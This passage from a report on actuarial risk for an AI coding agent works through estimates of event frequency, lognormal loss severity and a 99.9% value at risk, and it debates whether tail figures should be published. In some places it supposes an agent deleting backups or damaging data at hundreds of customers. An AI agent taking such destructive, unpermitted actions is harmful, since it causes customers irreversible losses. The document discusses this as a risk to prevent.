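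Late reports need a separate correction. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates how long incidents take to appear in a database and uses those delays to estimate how many recent incidents have yet to be reported. It also includes search trends to help separate a rise in risk from a rise in attention.

### A discount on old data

The old log is usually still at least partly relevant to a new model. The developer can lower $\delta$, which scales the logged events and the sessions by the same factor. The table again assumes that the log is complete.

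| Weight on the log | Estimate, prior mean 2 | Estimate, prior mean 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| 25% | 1.84 | 2.30 |
| 10% | 2.26 | 3.4 |
| 0% | 2.91 | 11.9 |

Even a 10% weight on the old sessions, equivalent to 0.3 events in 400,000 sessions, lowers the last estimate from 11.9 to 3.4. The developer would therefore gain a lot from finding out whether that weight should be 10% or zero, for example by running the new model on a sample of old tasks.

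*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, is stricter. It gives each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the components the evidence depends on. By default, a major change to the model invalidates all evidence that depends critically on it, and the claims that evidence supported go back to "unresolved". Under this rule, the log would get no weight in the new estimate. That is safer if the new model is worse in a way nobody expected, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on the public records.

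Discounting old data removes false confidence in it but adds no information about the new model. The weight taken from the log goes to the prior and the expert, so the reporting probability of public records becomes more important. If the developer gives the log a weight of 25% and also allows for events missing from it, the estimate with the original prior is about 2.3.

### Severity

The geometric mean of the three recorded losses is about $41,600. The developer assumes that the logarithm of a loss has a standard deviation of $\sigma=2$. The precisions are 1 for the industry, $3/2^2=0.75$ for the three losses and $1/1.5^2\approx0.44$ for the expert, which gives weights of 46%, 34% and 20%. The combined median is about $54,000.

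The average loss is much higher. If the median were exactly $54,000, the average would be $e^{2^2/2}\approx7.4$ times as much, or about $400,000. But the log of the median has a posterior variance of $1/2.19\approx0.46$, and allowing for this uncertainty raises the average to

$$54{,}000\times e^{(4+0.46)/2}\approx\$500{,}000.$$

At 1.26 events per million sessions, the developer should expect about five events in the next four million sessions, at a total cost of about $2.5 million, or 63 cents per session.

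The developer paid $242,000 over the last four million sessions, about a tenth of the expected cost. The estimated frequency is 1.7 times the logged frequency, and the estimated average loss is 6.2 times the logged average of $81,000. About 93% of the expected cost comes from losses above $200,000, the largest loss on record, and the estimated size of those losses follows from the lognormal curve and the assumed $\sigma$.

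The log contains too few losses to determine $\sigma$ precisely. The three losses have a standard deviation of 1.4 on the logarithmic scale, but the 95% interval for $\sigma$ runs from 0.75 to 9. Raising $\sigma$ from 2 to 2.5 barely changes the median loss but increases the average loss 3.3-fold, to $1.65 million.

The table changes one part of the calculation at a time:

| Change | Expected cost, 4 million sessions |
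|---|---|
| None | $2.5 million |
| No expert on frequency | $1.8 million |
| Public records caught a tenth of events | $2.7 million |
| Log probably misses some events (mean $q$ of 59%) | $3.6 million |
| Log gets 25% weight for frequency | $3.7 million |
| Log gets no weight for frequency | $5.8 million |
| Log gets no weight, and public records caught a tenth | $24 million |
| $\sigma=1.5$ | $0.95 million |
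| $\sigma=2.5$ | $8.4 million |

With a relevant log, $\sigma$ matters more than anything in the frequency model. Without one, the reporting probability of public records matters even more.

Some of the spread in losses comes from differences between customers, which the developer could measure. Xu and colleagues simulated an insurer that charged every customer of the same product the same premium. Customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Splitting the risk cell by type of customer would lower $\sigma$ within each new cell, but the three losses would then be divided among several cells.

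The developer can also limit large losses directly. Trout and colleagues suggest using adversarial tests to find the worst damage a system can do. If an agent lacks permission to delete backups, even under sustained attack, the developer has good reason to cut off part of the severity distribution.

### The 99.9% figure

For the bad run, the developer wants the 99.9% value at risk over the next four million sessions. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (Shevchenko, 2008) recommends drawing new parameters for each simulated period, so that the estimate reflects uncertainty about $\lambda$ and the median loss as well as chance variation.

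A formula in Shevchenko's 2009 review gives nearly the same answer without a simulation, because one huge loss usually dominates a very bad total:

$$\text{VaR}_{99.9\%}\approx F^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{0.001}{E[N]}\right),$$

where $F^{-1}$ gives the loss size that a single event stays below with the stated probability. With about five expected events, the developer needs the loss that only one event in 5,050 exceeds. That point is 3.54 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. The standard deviation for a new loss is $\sqrt{4+0.46}\approx2.11$, so the result is $54{,}000\times e^{3.54\times2.11}\approx\$96$ million.

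This is close to a lower bound, because it leaves out the other losses in the same period. They would add roughly $6 million, so a full simulation should give around $100 million. If the developer had treated the median as known, the formula would have given only $65 million.

| Assumed $\sigma$ | Median loss | Average loss | Expected cost | 99.9% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $51,000 | $190,000 | $0.95 million | $16 million |
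| 2 | $54,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 million | $96 million |
| 2.5 | $56,000 | $1.65 million | $8.4 million | $565 million |

The medians in the three rows are within 10% of each other, but the values at risk differ by a factor of 36. More simulation wouldn't reduce this difference, because with a million simulated periods the random error of the 99.9% figure is only about 3%.

The developer could also put a prior on $\sigma$. Shevchenko's 2008 paper gives formulas for this with two sources of information. But the prior in those formulas gives some probability to extremely large values of $\sigma$, and the average loss grows so quickly with $\sigma$ that the expected cost becomes infinite. A cruder way to avoid this is to allow only a few values of $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 1.5, 2 or 2.5 with final probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, the expected cost is $3.6 million and the value at risk is about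 $225 million. The 25% chance that $\sigma$ is 2.5 accounts for more than half of the expected cost.

All of these figures assume that losses follow a lognormal distribution. In the base case, the expected number of losses above $1 million in four million sessions is 0.42. The developer could keep that number but replace the lognormal curve above $1 million with a Pareto tail. The formula from Shevchenko's 2009 review then gives a value at risk of $56 million for a tail index of 1.5, $420 million for an index of 1 and $5.6 billion for an index of 0.7. The developer can't use the log to choose between these indices because it contains no loss above $1 million.

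Shevchenko's 2008 paper also tested estimates from a larger record. It simulated losses from a lognormal distribution with $\sigma=2$, for which the true 99.9% figure was 4,900 units. After five years and 43 losses, the best-fitting parameters gave an estimate of 800. Allowing for uncertainty in the parameters raised the estimate to 2,100, still less than half the true figure, even though both calculations correctly assumed that the losses were lognormal.

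### Whether to publish a tail figure

Srivastava would not give a 99.9% figure for this case, because under R-BED an analyst reports a tail measure only where "a defensible loss distribution exists". Otherwise they report stress scenarios and bounds. A stress scenario describes a severe but plausible event and lists its assumptions, without assigning a probability. The organisation then asks whether it could withstand the event.

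For the coding agent, a scenario might be a faulty update that damages data at 500 customers before anyone notices. If each recovery costs $200,000, the largest amount in the log, the total is $100 million. That is about the same as the 99.9% value at risk, but a Poisson model with a mean of five gives 500 events a probability of practically zero. A developer that relied only on the value at risk would prepare for one enormous loss and overlook a common cause that produces hundreds of moderate ones.

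Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, also doubt in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that a number can serve the purpose that capital serves at a bank. They adapt a bank formula for credit losses to AI agents, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius" (how far the damage spreads). All their parameters are illustrative, and they call calibration to real data the central open problem. They also argue that where harm is irreversible and human review can't intercept the action, only prevention reduces the risk. A developer that accepts this would restrict the agent's power to delete backups whether the tail figure was $16 million or $565 million.

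The first argument for publishing figures anyway is that the developer must choose a policy limit, a cash reserve and a set of permissions, and each choice implies a view about large losses. Shaffer and Voicu cite the risk analysts Hubbard and Seiersen, who argue that any observation that reduces uncertainty is a measurement, so a calibrated range qualifies even without a precise count. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that probability distributions avoid the false precision of single scores, and that analysts building such a model have to spell out what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur.

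Murray and colleagues point out that a numerical prediction is much easier to prove wrong than a claim that risk will rise "significantly". Predictions of frequency are easier to test than predictions about the tail. If the developer predicts five events and gets 20, something in the model is wrong, but checking a 99.9% figure would take thousands of comparable periods. Touzet and colleagues, who also favour numbers, concede that quantitative methods are only as reliable as their assumptions.

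Even a very wide range can help with a decision. Suppose the developer could halve the number of events by asking users to confirm every deletion outside the project folder. Over four million sessions, this safeguard would save about $0.5 million if $\sigma=1.5$, $1.3 million if $\sigma=2$ and $4.2 million if $\sigma=2.5$. If it costs $400,000, it is worth buying in all three cases. If it costs $2 million, the decision depends on whether $\sigma$ is nearer 2 or 2.5, so the developer knows to investigate $\sigma$ before buying.

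That example uses the expected cost, however, which R-BED allows when it is reported with its uncertainty. The dispute is about the last column of the table, and there Srivastava has the better argument. The range from $16 million to $565 million comes from three hand-picked values of $\sigma$, so it is not a confidence interval, and the Pareto figures show that the true value could easily lie outside it. A single figure of $96 million would be worse, because readers would probably remember the number and forget that it rests on three losses. But R-BED also requires someone to judge which stress scenarios are plausible, and Srivastava says that none of the framework has been empirically validated.

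The developer could publish the expected cost with its range and the stress scenario, but give the tail figures only in a table that names the assumption behind each one. Whoever uses the table must still decide which row to act on. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the same choice for regulators, who can use the upper end of a range to be cautious or the lower end to avoid unnecessary requirements. An insurer setting a policy limit for this agent would also have to choose, and the upper end is 36 times the lower.
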